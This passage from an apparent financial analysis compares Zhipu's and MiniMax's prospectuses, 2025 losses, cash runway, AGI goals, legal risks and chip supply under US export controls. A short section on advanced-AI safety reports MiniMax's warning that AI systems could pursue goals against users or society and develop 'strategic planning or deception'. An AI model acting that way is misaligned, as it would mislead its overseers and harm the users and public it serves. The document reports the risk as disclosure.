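| Revaluation loss, mainly on preferred shares | 60.5 | 176.8 | 214.2 | 313.5 | 1,589.9 |
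| Net loss | 73.7 | 269.2 | 465.2 | 512.0 | 1,871.6 |
| Adjusted net loss | 12.2 | 89.1 | 244.2 | 186.3 | 250.9 |
| Operating cash outflow | 11.0 | 64.5 | 258.5 | 209.4 | see below |
| Cash, deposits and financial investments at end of period | 72.7 | 313.8 | 880.6 | 1,102.2 | 1,050.3 |

MiniMax had no revenue in 2022. In the first nine months of 2025 it bought US$143.6 million of goods and services from its five largest suppliers, about 2.7 times its revenue, down from 4.9 times in 2024. Like Zhipu, it spent most of the money on training models.

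MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* shows that its adjusted net loss grew by less than 3% in 2025, while revenue grew by 159%. Part of what limited the loss could not be repeated. Research cost US$63.8 million more than in 2024, while gross profit rose by only US$16.3 million. The loss stayed down mainly because MiniMax cut selling and distribution expenses by US$35.1 million, to US$51.9 million. It also had US$40.4 million of other income, twice its gross profit, including US$27.3 million of gains on the wealth-management products and bank deposits where it kept its spare cash. Without this other income, the adjusted loss would have been about US$291 million.

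The apps brought in 67.2% of revenue in 2025, and the Open Platform and related business services brought in the other 32.8%. The business share rose sharply at the end of the year. Subtracting the nine-month figures from the full-year ones gives fourth-quarter revenue of US$15.1 million from apps and US$10.5 million, or 41% of the total, from the platform and business services. These services had averaged US$5.1 million a quarter until then. The launches of M2 in October and the coding subscription in November are the obvious explanation, though MiniMax attributes the year's growth in this business simply to more paying customers.

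MiniMax earned 69.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in 2024, 73.1% in the first nine months of 2025 and 73.0% in the full year. Zhipu's split is almost the reverse, with most revenue coming from mainland China, which is one reason "Chinese AI demand" is a poor single explanation for both companies.

Customer concentration at MiniMax fell quickly too. The five largest customers supplied 60.5% of revenue in 2023, 44.1% in 2024 and 21.7% in the first nine months of 2025, and the largest alone supplied 37.2%, 30.9% and 14.7%. These shares are high for a company that sells to millions of individuals, and advertising seems to explain them. In 2024 MiniMax earned US$9.4 million from its largest customer, more than the US$8.7 million it earned from its entire enterprise business, so that customer must have been paying at least partly for advertising in the apps. MiniMax sells this space through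 "mediation platforms", which place advertisements from many sources. Advertising in Talkie and Xingye brought in US$14.6 million that year.

### How preferred shares became a loss

MiniMax's net loss for 2025 was more than seven times its adjusted loss. Almost all of the difference comes from preferred shares it sold to private investors before listing.

MiniMax counted these shares as a debt because the investors had buy-back rights. It recorded the debt at fair value, an estimate of what the shares were worth on the date of the accounts. As a simplified example, suppose an investor pays US$100 million for 10% of a company and still holds 10% when the company lists.

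| US$ million | Value of the company | Investor's 10%, recorded as debt | Loss recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor pays in US$100 million | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| A later funding round sets a higher value | 1,500 | 150 | 50 |
| Day before listing | 3,000 | 300 | 150 |
| Listing | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The company received US$100 million and spent nothing, but it reported losses of US$200 million because its valuation rose. If its value had fallen, it would have reported a profit. When the company lists, it moves US$300 million from debt to shareholders' equity, the part of its assets that belongs to its owners. The past losses of US$200 million stay in the accounts, so equity is US$100 million, the amount of cash the investor paid in.

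MiniMax's debt to preferred shareholders was US$1,582 million at the start of 2025. Over the next nine months, about US$426 million of new investment and US$313 million of revaluation losses raised it to US$2,321 million. Another US$1,276 million of revaluation losses, four-fifths of the year's total, came in the last quarter as the offering approached, so the debt must have been about US$3.6 billion at the end of the year. The August funding round had valued the company at US$4.24 billion. By the end of December, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) was reporting a value of up to US$6.5 billion for the offering.

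The path from the net loss to the adjusted loss is then short:

| US$ million | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Net loss | 1,871.6 |
| Less revaluation loss | −1,589.9 |
| Less share-based pay | −24.0 |
| Less listing expenses | −6.9 |
| Adjusted net loss | 250.9 |

MiniMax's preferred shares stopped counting as debt when it listed on 9 January 2026. At the end of December, the company had reported liabilities US$2.65 billion greater than its assets. Without the preferred shares, it would have had net assets of a little under US$1 billion, roughly equal to its cash and investments. MiniMax may record one last revaluation for the days between the end of December and the listing, but after that a rising share price no longer produces a loss.

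Zhipu's loss looks similar on paper. (The commonly quoted RMB4.70 billion is the part that belongs to Zhipu's own shareholders. The whole group lost RMB4.72 billion, including the share of outside investors in its subsidiaries.) Its adjusted figure leaves out the same kinds of item:

| RMB million | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Net loss | 4,718.2 |
| Less increase in debt to investors | −937.4 |
| Less share-based pay | −558.3 |
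| Less listing expenses | −40.6 |
| Adjusted net loss | 3,182.0 |

The debt to investors accounts for only 20% of Zhipu's net loss, which seems to reflect a different way of measuring the debt rather than a smaller rise in the company's value. The increases in the debt that Zhipu recorded from 2022 to 2025 total RMB1.61 billion. Together with the roughly RMB8.36 billion it had raised from private investors, that comes to RMB9.97 billion, within about 1% of the RMB10.07 billion it owed investors at the end of 2025. This suggests that the debt grew much like a loan, by the original price plus an agreed return, regardless of what the shares would fetch. Zhipu attributes the larger increase in 2025 to new investment that carried buy-back rights and does not mention a higher valuation.

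Investors with buy-back rights held about 59% of Zhipu's shares on average during 2025. At the offer price of HK$116.20, a stake of that size was worth around RMB25 billion, two and a half times the recorded debt. Zhipu would have reported a far bigger loss for the same business if it had used MiniMax's method, so comparing the two companies' net losses is almost meaningless.

Zhipu's liabilities exceeded its assets by RMB8.11 billion on 31 December 2025. Without its debt to investors, which turned into equity on 8 January 2026, it would have had net assets of RMB1.96 billion.

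Adjusted losses are a better basis for comparison, but they exclude share-based pay. Paying staff in shares saves cash, but it is a real cost to existing shareholders because it dilutes their stakes. The exclusion matters much more at Zhipu, where share-based pay rose from RMB23.6 million in 2024 to RMB558.3 million in 2025. Including share-based pay in the adjusted figures gives 2025 losses of RMB3.74 billion for Zhipu and US$275 million for MiniMax.

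### How long the cash would have lasted

Companies listing under Chapter 18C commonly estimate how many months they can keep operating. Zhipu and MiniMax both did this, but they included different items in their calculations.

Zhipu put its cash use at RMB327.3 million a month, based on the first half of 2025. At the end of October it had RMB8.94 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, enough for 27.3 months at that rate. The offering was expected to raise RMB3.79 billion after expenses, before any over-allotment shares, which would extend the period to 38.9 months. Zhipu planned to keep only a tenth of the proceeds for working capital and general purposes, and counting only that tenth gives 28.5 months.

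Both of Zhipu's inputs need some adjustment. The RMB327.3 million includes money that Zhipu moved into wealth-management products rather than spent. Its operations used RMB221 million a month in that half-year. Much of the RMB8.94 billion was unused bank credit. At the end of December, Zhipu had RMB5.24 billion of such credit but only RMB2.75 billion in cash, deposits and short-term investments. If Zhipu borrowed to cover research costs, it would have a debt that, unlike the investors' shares, it would have to repay, and its revenue is small.

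Zhipu announced its 2025 results without a cash-flow statement, but its balance sheet allows an estimate of how much cash it used that year. It took in about RMB2.33 billion from investors and added RMB0.55 billion of bank loans, while its cash and short-term holdings rose by RMB0.33 billion, so it must have used about RMB2.55 billion, or RMB213 million a month.

That is well below the adjusted loss of RMB3.18 billion. Depreciation explains part of the gap, since it lowers profit without using cash. Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026) puts it at RMB279 million for 2025. Unpaid bills explain more of the gap. At the end of the year, Zhipu owed RMB727 million in computing fees, up from RMB269 million a year earlier, and it would have to pay this debt in 2026.

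MiniMax forecast that it would use US$27.9 million a month in 2025, counting operations, equipment and lease payments. At the end of September it had US$1,046 million available, including US$39 million of bank credit. At the forecast rate, that would last 37.5 months, until about November 2028. This is a calculation from those two figures, because the number of months is blacked out in the published draft of the prospectus. Liao reported expected net proceeds of about US$490 million, which would extend the period to 55 months, into the spring of 2030.

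MiniMax used less cash in 2025 than forecast. It had used US$211 million in the first nine months, so reaching the forecast average of US$27.9 million a month would have required using about US$41 million a month in the last quarter. Its cash and investments fell by only US$52 million that quarter, or about US$17 million a month, with no new funding round. That makes the 2025 average roughly US$22 million a month.

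| | Available at start | Use per month | Months without the offering | Months with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, company's method, October 2025 | RMB8,943m | RMB327m | 27 | 39 |
| Zhipu, without bank credit, December 2025 | RMB2,745m | RMB327m | 8 | 20 |
| Zhipu, without bank credit, at the estimated 2025 rate | RMB2,745m | RMB213m | 13 | 31 |
| MiniMax, company's forecast, September 2025 | US$1,046m | US$27.9m | 37 | 55 |
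| MiniMax, without bank credit, at the estimated 2025 rate | US$1,030m | US$22m | 47 | 69 |

(The last row leaves out US$20 million of cash that MiniMax could not freely use.)

So Zhipu needed the money soon and MiniMax did not. Tiger Brokers' *What If KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Had Listed on the STAR Market* compares Zhipu's RMB2.55 billion of cash in June 2025 with the RMB1.33 billion that operations had used in six months, and argues that officials in Shanghai would have questioned whether the company could stay in business. The comparison leaves out Zhipu's bank credit, which was large. But Zhipu's directors relied on the conversion of investors' shares, the proceeds of the offering and a cash forecast, as well as the unused credit, when they judged that the company could continue for another year.

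These periods all assume that spending stays level, which it had not done in any earlier year. If Zhipu's monthly cash use had doubled from the estimated 2025 rate, its cash and the offering proceeds together would have lasted about 15 months.

### Whether the losses grow with the business

Many observers who read the accounts worried that a developer must train a larger model every year just to keep its customers, so that its revenue never catches up with its costs. Zhou, in *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*, linked Zhipu's widening losses to a surge in spending on research and computing. Bamboo Works described the Chinese AI industry as "a frenzied dash for cash" when Zhipu sought a second listing five months later.

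The annual figures for Zhipu partly support this. Its adjusted loss was 25 times as large in 2024 as in 2022, while its revenue was just over five times as large. But Tiger Brokers overstates the trend when it says research spending rose from 147% of revenue in 2022 to 835% in the first half of 2025. Zhipu earns most of its revenue in the second half of the year, which inflates the ratio in the first half. The ratio was 1,913% in the first half of 2024, but 703% for the full year and 439% for all of 2025.

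The half-year figures are even more encouraging. Zhipu's adjusted loss was RMB1,435 million in the second half of 2024, RMB1,752 million in the first half of 2025 and RMB1,430 million in the second half. Revenue in the second half of 2025 was twice that of a year earlier, while the adjusted loss, which had been growing rapidly, was about the same. The adjusted loss excludes share-based pay, which rose steeply in that half, so these figures make Zhipu's results look better than they were.

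Zhipu AI and MiniMax both had a positive gross profit in 2024 and 2025, so the average sale reduced their losses. The losses came from research, and managers choose how much of it to do. This is better than losing money on each customer, though perhaps not by much, since a developer that stopped training new models would probably lose its customers to one that hadn't.

At its 2025 gross margin, Zhipu would have needed revenue of about RMB8.5 billion to cover its other costs, or 12 times its actual revenue. MiniMax would have needed about US$1.07 billion, or 13 times its actual revenue. A higher gross margin would lower these figures, while more research spending would raise them. Before listing, MiniMax said it expected research spending to keep rising in 2026 and losses to continue for the foreseeable future.

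The more favorable reading is that the companies achieved a lot with little money. According to Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9*, MiniMax claims global leadership in models that handle text, speech and video, at roughly 1% of OpenAI's costs. Pandaily puts MiniMax's research spending to date at about US$642 million, but the accounts show US$450 million from 2022 to September 2025. Pandaily's figure may also include marketing and administration, since MiniMax spent US$647 million on all three together.

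The 1% figure is harder to check. It implies that OpenAI had spent roughly US$45 billion to US$65 billion, depending on which MiniMax total is used. Even if the figure is correct, an investor can learn little from a ratio of costs without a ratio of revenues. A later entrant can also catch up cheaply by copying published methods and avoiding its predecessors' failed experiments, but this doesn't make it cheap to take the lead.

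A comparison with Zhipu is better evidence of MiniMax's thrift, because both companies faced the same competitors and the same market for engineers. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was about US$103 million and its research spending about US$451 million, at the exchange rates it used for its offering. MiniMax had about three-quarters of that revenue and spent a little over half as much on research, and its models covered video, speech and music as well as text. MiniMax's adjusted loss was US$3.20 for each dollar of revenue, compared with US$4.40 at Zhipu.

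These accounts support the favorable reading fairly well for MiniMax's 2025 costs but only weakly for Zhipu's. Neither company had shown that it could hold research spending steady and still keep its customers, and it would need to do both to make a profit. MiniMax had enough cash to keep trying for three or four years, while Zhipu had enough for perhaps half as long unless it borrowed or sold more shares.

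## What the prospectuses say about AGI, staff and legal risks

Zhipu and MiniMax told investors that the research behind these losses was aimed at much more than their current products. Zhipu called its goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. MiniMax described a similar goal, and neither company gave a date for reaching it. MiniMax's most concrete legal risk was a copyright suit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had brought over its video generator, Hailuo. In February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax of training on the output of Claude, a risk that MiniMax had not named.

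### Two definitions of AGI

Zhipu says a machine that thinks like a person needs three abilities, which it calls deep thinking, cognition and tool use, and it groups its models by these abilities. For deep thinking, GLM-Z1 spends extra time on problems in mathematics and logic. The cognition models interpret or generate images, sound and video. For tool use, AutoGLM operates phone apps and websites on a user's behalf.

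Zhipu also divides the development of large language models into five stages, which ChinaTalk lists as pretraining, alignment and reasoning, self-learning, self-perception, and consciousness. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of examples. Alignment and reasoning cover the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. Zhipu tells investors that it cannot guarantee reaching the last two stages. It would also be hard to tell whether it had reached them, because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness.

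MiniMax wants to build AGI, which it defines more plainly as AI that performs "the full range of human intellectual tasks", including learning, planning and applying knowledge from one field in another. It argues that developers should work on language, vision and sound from the beginning, because people deal with the world through all three.

ChinaTalk goes too far when it takes this to mean that MiniMax is pursuing video and audio instead of language models, since the company's flagship, M2, is a language model. It is more convincing when it argues that each company's idea of AGI suits its own products. Zhipu's three faculties match its product categories, while MiniMax's emphasis on sight and sound suits a company that sells video, speech and invented characters. MiniMax also foresees a "'Her'-style moment", named after the film about a man who falls in love with an operating system, when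 everyone will have an AI companion that truly knows them.

When Zhipu released GLM-4.6 in September 2025, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said AGI was too vague a concept to put on a timetable, The Express Tribune reported. He thought AI might surpass people in one or several respects by 2030 but would probably still fall far short in many others.

The forecasts with dates are about sales. Zhipu's consultants expected the Chinese market for large language models to grow from RMB5.3 billion in 2024 to RMB101.1 billion in 2030. MiniMax put the world market at US$10.7 billion in 2024 and US$206.5 billion in 2029. Even if these forecasts are right, market growth alone would not make either company profitable. If Zhipu kept its 6.6% share of the Chinese market, it would have revenue of about RMB6.7 billion in 2030, but it needed about RMB8.5 billion to cover its 2025 costs at that year's gross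 margin. MiniMax, with 0.3% of the world market, would have about US$0.6 billion in 2029, but needed US$1.07 billion on the same basis. Each would need a larger market share or a better margin, and costs have so far risen every year.

### How the proceeds relate to AGI

Zhipu allocated 70% of its net proceeds, or HK$2.92 billion (US$375 million), to research on general-purpose large models. It allocated 10% each to its model platform, to its partner network and strategic investments, and to general purposes. The research allocation covers anything that improves a general model, so it did not commit Zhipu to work on self-perception or consciousness. At the 2025 rate of research spending, this allocation would last about ten months.

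On the day of the listing, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, announced X-Lab, a unit for more speculative work. TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company* (2026) reports that X-Lab will explore new model designs and "new cognitive paradigms" and start new projects, in line with the company's long-term plan for AGI.

MiniMax set aside 10% of its net proceeds, or HK$381.8 million, for working capital and general purposes. It planned to spend the rest on basic research and product development, including work on its apps and the Open Platform.

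In its results for 2025, Zhipu gave this formula: "AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale". The upper bound is the hardest work a model can do, which Zhipu believes determines the price it can charge. The formula is therefore close to the ordinary definition of revenue, price multiplied by quantity. It leaves out the cost of computing, which made up most of Zhipu's spending.

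Zhipu used the same argument for its planned second listing. In June 2026 Zheng Qinkai, the technical lead of its coding-model team, told reporters that "our mission is to obtain AGI" and that all the company's resources were helping it raise the upper bound, according to RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. So Zhipu will probably spend any new money on larger or better models before it tries to make a profit.

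### Researchers and their pay

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 657 | about 300 |
| Research spending per researcher, 2025 | US$690,000 | US$840,000 |
| Share-based pay, 2025 | US$79 million | US$24 million |
| Registered patents in China | 86 | 74 |

(The amounts per researcher divide spending for the whole of 2025 by the staff numbers in the prospectuses. Zhipu's number is for June 2025.)

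MiniMax spends less on research than Zhipu because its team is much smaller, although it spends more per researcher. Most of this money pays for computing, so the figures are a poor measure of salaries. ChinaTalk found that MiniMax also keeps its staff small by hiring outside firms for content moderation, digital marketing and data labelling. Zhipu outsources some data labelling too.

Zhipu emphasises its academic roots at Tsinghua to investors, while MiniMax advertises a "flat and nimble" organisation, with research groups for text, images and video, audio, computing infrastructure, and product development. The average age of MiniMax's researchers is under 30, and its core team includes former employees of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. MiniMax lists among its risk factors that a former employer could accuse a new recruit of bringing trade secrets.

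Both companies pay staff partly in shares, and the cost rose steeply as the listings approached. Zhipu recorded RMB399 million of its RMB558 million of share-based pay for 2025 in the second half of the year. MiniMax recorded US$15 million of its US$24 million in the last quarter. Some of the Zhipu employees' shares also strengthen the founders' control, because staff hold them through two partnerships that are part of a group that has agreed to vote together.

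Both companies warn that they depend on their senior managers and researchers. Nearly all technology companies give this warning, but it matters more at MiniMax, where Yan Junjie holds the three top posts and most of the votes. MiniMax has no insurance against the death of a key employee.

### Standard warnings and specific ones

Much of the risk section in a Hong Kong prospectus could apply to any technology company. MiniMax, for example, warns of wars, earthquakes and telecoms failures. The covers of both the MiniMax and Zhipu prospectuses caution about "inflated valuation due to the difficulty in valuing such companies", which is standard wording for a Chapter 18C listing.

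In its prospectus summary, MiniMax names five risks as the most significant: continuing losses, competition, copyright claims, flaws in its models or misuse of them, and research that may not pay off. Zhipu's summary has a longer list, which includes the uncertainty of ever achieving AGI, its reliance on outside suppliers of computing, and its short sales record. The list omits harm caused by a model's output, perhaps because Zhipu sells mostly to organisations, whose staff act as intermediaries between the model and the public.

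The warnings about losses are standard in form but proved accurate. Zhipu predicted a "significant increase" in its net loss for 2025, and the loss grew by 60%. It plans to become profitable by increasing revenue faster than expenses, but the prospectus summary gives no date.

Zhipu and MiniMax both warn that larger competitors have more money, data and computing power. Zhipu also argues that it has an advantage because some businesses avoid buying AI from technology giants that compete with them. This is plausible for a bank or a retailer, but Alibaba and Tencent own shares in both Zhipu and MiniMax, so such customers might still hesitate.

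Zhipu's latest trading figures also show that its customer count is a poor measure of demand. It had more than 12,000 institutional customers by the end of September 2025, up from about 8,000 in June. Yet its customers used an average of 4.2 trillion tokens a day in November, slightly less than the 4.6 trillion that Guosen Securities gives for the first half of the year. The new customers may have been small, or Zhipu may have had fewer free users.

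MiniMax warns that competitors can use its free open-weight models to build products that take away its customers. It adds that courts have never interpreted many open-source licences, so a ruling could restrict how it sells its own models. Zhipu expects open models to drive technical progress while closed ones lead in commercial use, according to ChinaTalk. If that is right, Zhipu's free models serve mainly as advertising for its paid ones.

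### Companion apps, harmful output and regulation

MiniMax's fullest warnings about harm to users concern companion apps. The company says that users, especially minors and other vulnerable people, could become emotionally dependent on its products, and that a product could encourage self-harm, suicide or violence. It notes that people have already sued other AI companies over such cases. Regulators or app stores could respond by requiring age limits or removing an app.

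Apple had already removed Talkie from the App Store in certain countries once, from mid-December 2024 to mid-February 2025, and average daily downloads fell by about 16,800. MiniMax maintains that Talkie had no defect and broke no law, and that Apple never gave a reason. But MiniMax changed the app during those two months to improve "risk management and user experience", so it presumably had some idea of what the problem might be. The damage did not last, since Talkie and Xingye had far more monthly users in 2025 than in 2024. Still, the episode showed that one American company could interrupt a product that, together with Xingye, supplied about a third of MiniMax's revenue.

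Zhipu mainly presents its low rate of false output as a selling point. Its prospectus cites a leaderboard on which GLM-4.5 had the second-lowest rate of "hallucination", or invented answers, in the world in September 2025. The test measured how often models made things up in response to misleading questions. A low rate on one test is encouraging, but a bank or city government would need to know how often the model makes mistakes with the customer's own records.

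Chinese rules on generative AI apply to both companies. Developers must obtain their training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They are also responsible for the content their services produce. Prohibited content ranges from defamation and obscenity to superstition and material that "impairs the national dignity". MiniMax concedes that its filters may miss some banned content. Its Xingye app must comply with these rules, while Talkie is subject to foreign courts and app stores, which have different concerns.

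The warnings about stolen or leaked data are mostly standard, but MiniMax has more at stake than many companies because people tell companion apps very private things. It has users in more than 200 countries and regions, so one leak could bring claims under many privacy laws. MiniMax has no insurance against cyberattacks.

American limits on investment in Chinese AI are another risk for MiniMax. Under a US rule in force since January 2025, Americans who invest in certain Chinese AI developers must notify the Treasury, and they may not invest at all if the developer's models exceed set limits on training computation or have certain uses. MiniMax believed that it fell into the category that requires only notification, but a much larger training run could exceed the limits and make it harder to raise money privately from Americans. Shares that already trade on an exchange can be exempt, though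 the US government was considering whether to extend the rule to them. Separate controls on chips, and Zhipu's place on the Entity List, affect what the companies can buy.

### The studios' suit over Hailuo

On 16 September 2025, a group of film companies including Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California. According to MiniMax's description of the complaint, they accuse it of direct and secondary infringement. The direct claim is that MiniMax itself used Hailuo to create and display pictures and videos of well-known characters. The secondary claim is that MiniMax knew, or should have known, that users could make such pictures and videos, and that it profited from them.

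MiniMax denies both claims. It argues that Hailuo produces something only when a user asks for it, so the user, not the company, makes any copy. It also describes Hailuo as a general-purpose tool with lawful uses and says the company gains no direct financial benefit from infringement. The first argument is easier to make when a user types in a character's name than when the company itself displays the pictures.

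The studios asked for up to US$150,000 per infringed work, the most that US law allows, and listed about 500 registered films and programmes. MiniMax disclosed a worst case of US$75 million, which is the product of those two figures. That is nearly as much as its 2025 revenue but about 7% of its cash and investments at the end of that year.

MiniMax's directors consider an award of the full amount "extremely remote", with some justification. The highest award applies only to wilful infringement. Otherwise, the legal limit is US$30,000 per work, or US$15 million for 500 works. The directors also argue that a character who appears in several registered films should not count as a new work each time. The studios could instead claim their actual losses and MiniMax's profits from the infringement. Those profits may be small, since MiniMax's apps as a group barely cover their direct costs.

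An injunction, a court order to stop, could cost MiniMax more than the damages, because Hailuo was supplying about a third of its revenue. MiniMax expects a court would at most require it to block particular characters, which it says very few Hailuo users want. The banks sponsoring the listing agreed after examining user numbers from June to November 2025 and testing Hailuo's output. But they were being paid to bring MiniMax to market, and they relied on MiniMax's own lawyers for the legal analysis.

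The US$75 million limit covers only the works listed so far. MiniMax acknowledges that these studios could add claims, that other copyright owners could sue, and that its training data may include material used without all the necessary permissions. A court that objected to the training could order MiniMax to remove the data and retrain the model, which would be much more expensive than blocking a few characters. MiniMax has no litigation insurance, so it would have to pay for any of this itself. When MiniMax listed, the case was at an early stage, and the company could not predict its length or outcome.

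### Anthropic's accusation

In February 2026, about six weeks after MiniMax listed, Anthropic accused it and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. This means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, in breach of its terms. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and said the company had concentrated on coding and the use of software tools.

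Anthropic competes with MiniMax in coding, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account records. But the accusation is specific and concerns the abilities that MiniMax had advertised in M2.

MiniMax's risk factors on intellectual property do not mention training on a competitor's model. The nearest warning is that someone might accuse the company of using trade secrets, or data collected from websites against their terms of service. A careful reader could have taken this as a hint, but could not have learned from it that MiniMax might depend on an American competitor for training material. In discussing export controls, MiniMax had also assured investors that its research did not rely on American technology "to any material extent". That assurance looks doubtful if Anthropic is right about the scale of the copying.

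The accusation also matters for MiniMax's claim to have built good models cheaply, because answers from a stronger model can replace some of the expensive work of preparing training examples. If Anthropic and other developers get better at stopping rivals from collecting their models' answers, MiniMax may have to spend more to keep up.

### The safety of advanced AI

MiniMax discusses the dangers of advanced AI more directly than one might expect in a share offering. It warns that AI systems could pursue goals that conflict with those of users or society, and could develop unanticipated abilities such as "strategic planning or deception". Competition between developers, it says, may make these dangers worse. The consequences it lists are damage to its reputation, attention from regulators and a loss of users' trust. This focus is normal for a prospectus, because its readers need to know how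 they could lose money, but it leaves out the harm such a system might do to others.

MiniMax's prospectus describes alignment with humans mainly as a way to improve the product. Training on people's ratings of answers makes a model follow instructions better, and MiniMax says aligned models are more accurate, have a better tone and handle inappropriate requests better. These are real benefits, but they do not address whether a much more capable model would deceive the people training it. MiniMax lists no safety group among its research groups.

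Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, the only Chinese developer to do so, according to ChinaTalk. Companies that sign agree to define which risks from their most advanced models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they cannot keep its risks below that level. The summary of Zhipu's prospectus, however, lists only one risk about AGI, which is that the company may never achieve it. The summary reports GLM-4.5's scores on twelve performance tests but gives no safety threshold or results from tests for dangerous abilities.

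## Export controls and the shortage of chips, from the listed risk to December 2026

Both companies also warned investors about their supply of computing power. Zhipu named its reliance on outside suppliers of computing as one of its main risks, while MiniMax played down its reliance on American technology. Within weeks of its listing in January 2026, Zhipu was short of computing power and began rationing its coding subscription. In December, MiniMax's founder blamed limited computing power for the shortcomings of the company's new flagship model, M4. American export controls and fast-growing demand both contribute to the shortage.

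### What the United States restricts

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. The United States tightened the limits a year later, after the chip designer Nvidia produced slower versions that fell just below them. The rules also cover chips made in other countries, because nearly all advanced chips depend on American design software or manufacturing equipment.

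Other controls restrict the machines for making advanced chips, which limits how many of these chips Chinese factories can produce. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor.

The Entity List adds restrictions on particular organisations. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, describes them as "supplemental" to the general rules. Officials from several departments can add an organisation to the list by majority vote, but they need a unanimous vote to remove one.

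### What Zhipu's listing forbids and allows

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added ten Zhipu companies to its Entity List on 16 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). They were the main Beijing company and nine affiliates, some of them in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. BIS said they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through AI research. It gave no examples, and Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

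Anyone supplying these companies with an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which BIS refuses by default. The rules cover American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign products with American content, so an ordinary server part needs a licence just as an AI chip does. The notice exempted goods already on their way if they were exported before 18 February 2025.

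The restrictions on Zhipu are somewhat milder than those on 16 other organisations that BIS listed the same day, including companies in the Sophgo chip-design group. Those organisations' entries have a "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made products, but Zhipu's does not. This probably makes little difference for AI chips, since the general rules already cover advanced chips made abroad, but it leaves Zhipu freer to buy other foreign electronics.

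The listing does not stop Zhipu from selling its models abroad or using published open-source software, and Americans may use its models. A supplier needs a licence to ship Nvidia servers to Zhipu, but Zhipu can rent time on servers that a cloud company obtained lawfully, because US officials have generally not treated remote use of a chip as an export.

MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the entity listing would damage business confidence and Zhipu's work with foreign partners. Some foreign partners may well have stayed away, but Zhipu still had customers in Southeast Asia that year and launched a coding subscription that it sold abroad.

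### Where the computing comes from

Zhipu rents most of its computing, which accounted for 72% of its research spending in the first half of 2025. That year it switched from leasing equipment to buying computing as a service. The Entity List may have encouraged the switch, because a service does not require anyone to deliver restricted equipment to Zhipu. But renting by the hour also suits a company that is short of cash, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the Entity List was the reason.

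MiniMax is not among the companies in the January 2025 notice, so suppliers to it face only the general rules on sales to China. It also relies on cloud companies, and it can rent from data centres outside China that have chips Nvidia may not sell to Chinese buyers. It has disclosed the most about its purchases from Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba is a large shareholder, so under the listing rules MiniMax must set an annual limit on these purchases and ask its other shareholders to approve any large increase. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular of 26 August, contains these figures:

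| US$ million | Purchases from Alibaba Cloud | Limit set at listing | Limit sought in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.1 | – | – |
| 2024 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 2025 | 75.9 | – | – |
| First half of 2026 | 75.6 | – | – |
| 2026, full year | – | 115 | 300 |
| 2027 | – | 125 | 400 |
| 2028 | – | 135 | 500 |

MiniMax bought as much from Alibaba in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. To use the whole new limit for 2026, it would have to buy about US$224 million in the second half, three times as much as in the first.

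MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba in 2025 equalled 30% of its research spending. That slightly overstates Alibaba's share of the research budget, since some of the computing served customers. MiniMax used the ratio to estimate its future needs. It planned to spend about US$1.62 billion of the money it raised in July on research and computing by the end of 2027, or US$92.6 million a month. Thirty per cent of that monthly amount over the last five and a half months of 2026 comes to US$153 million. Adding twice the first-half purchases gives US$304 million, which is very close to the limit MiniMax asked for.

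This calculation depends on Alibaba having computing to sell. A higher limit lets MiniMax spend more but does not reserve any chips. Alibaba also develops its own Qwen models, so in a shortage it has to choose between its own needs and those of a competitor in which it held 11.36% in August. MiniMax has little commercial leverage over Alibaba, because it sold Alibaba only US$0.5 million of API services in the first half of 2026, less than 1% of what it bought from Alibaba.

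### Why serving needs memory and training needs arithmetic

A chip can be reasonably good at running a finished model for users (inference) but poor at training one, because the two jobs place different demands on it.

To generate a token, a chip must read from memory all the weights the model uses for that token. M4 uses 66 billion of its weights for each token, which is 66 gigabytes if each weight takes up one byte. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read this data, is about 8,000 gigabytes a second for Nvidia's GB300 and about half that for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. A single 950DT could therefore produce at most about 60 tokens a second for one user, even if its processor were infinitely fast.

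Operators get round this limit by spreading the model over many chips that read in parallel, and by processing many users' requests together so that one reading of the weights serves several people. But each user's conversation history also takes up memory. With long documents or large programs, these histories fill the memory long before the processor is busy.

In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so it can use each weight many times after reading it, and processor speed matters much more. Thousands of chips also have to exchange results continually for weeks, which requires fast connections and few breakdowns.

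The 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity and bandwidth but only 13% of its computing power. On these figures, a company would need about two 950DTs to replace one GB300 for a job limited by memory, but nearly eight for a job limited by computing power. These ratios are only approximate for real systems, but the difference helps explain why Chinese chips were adopted faster for serving models than for training them.

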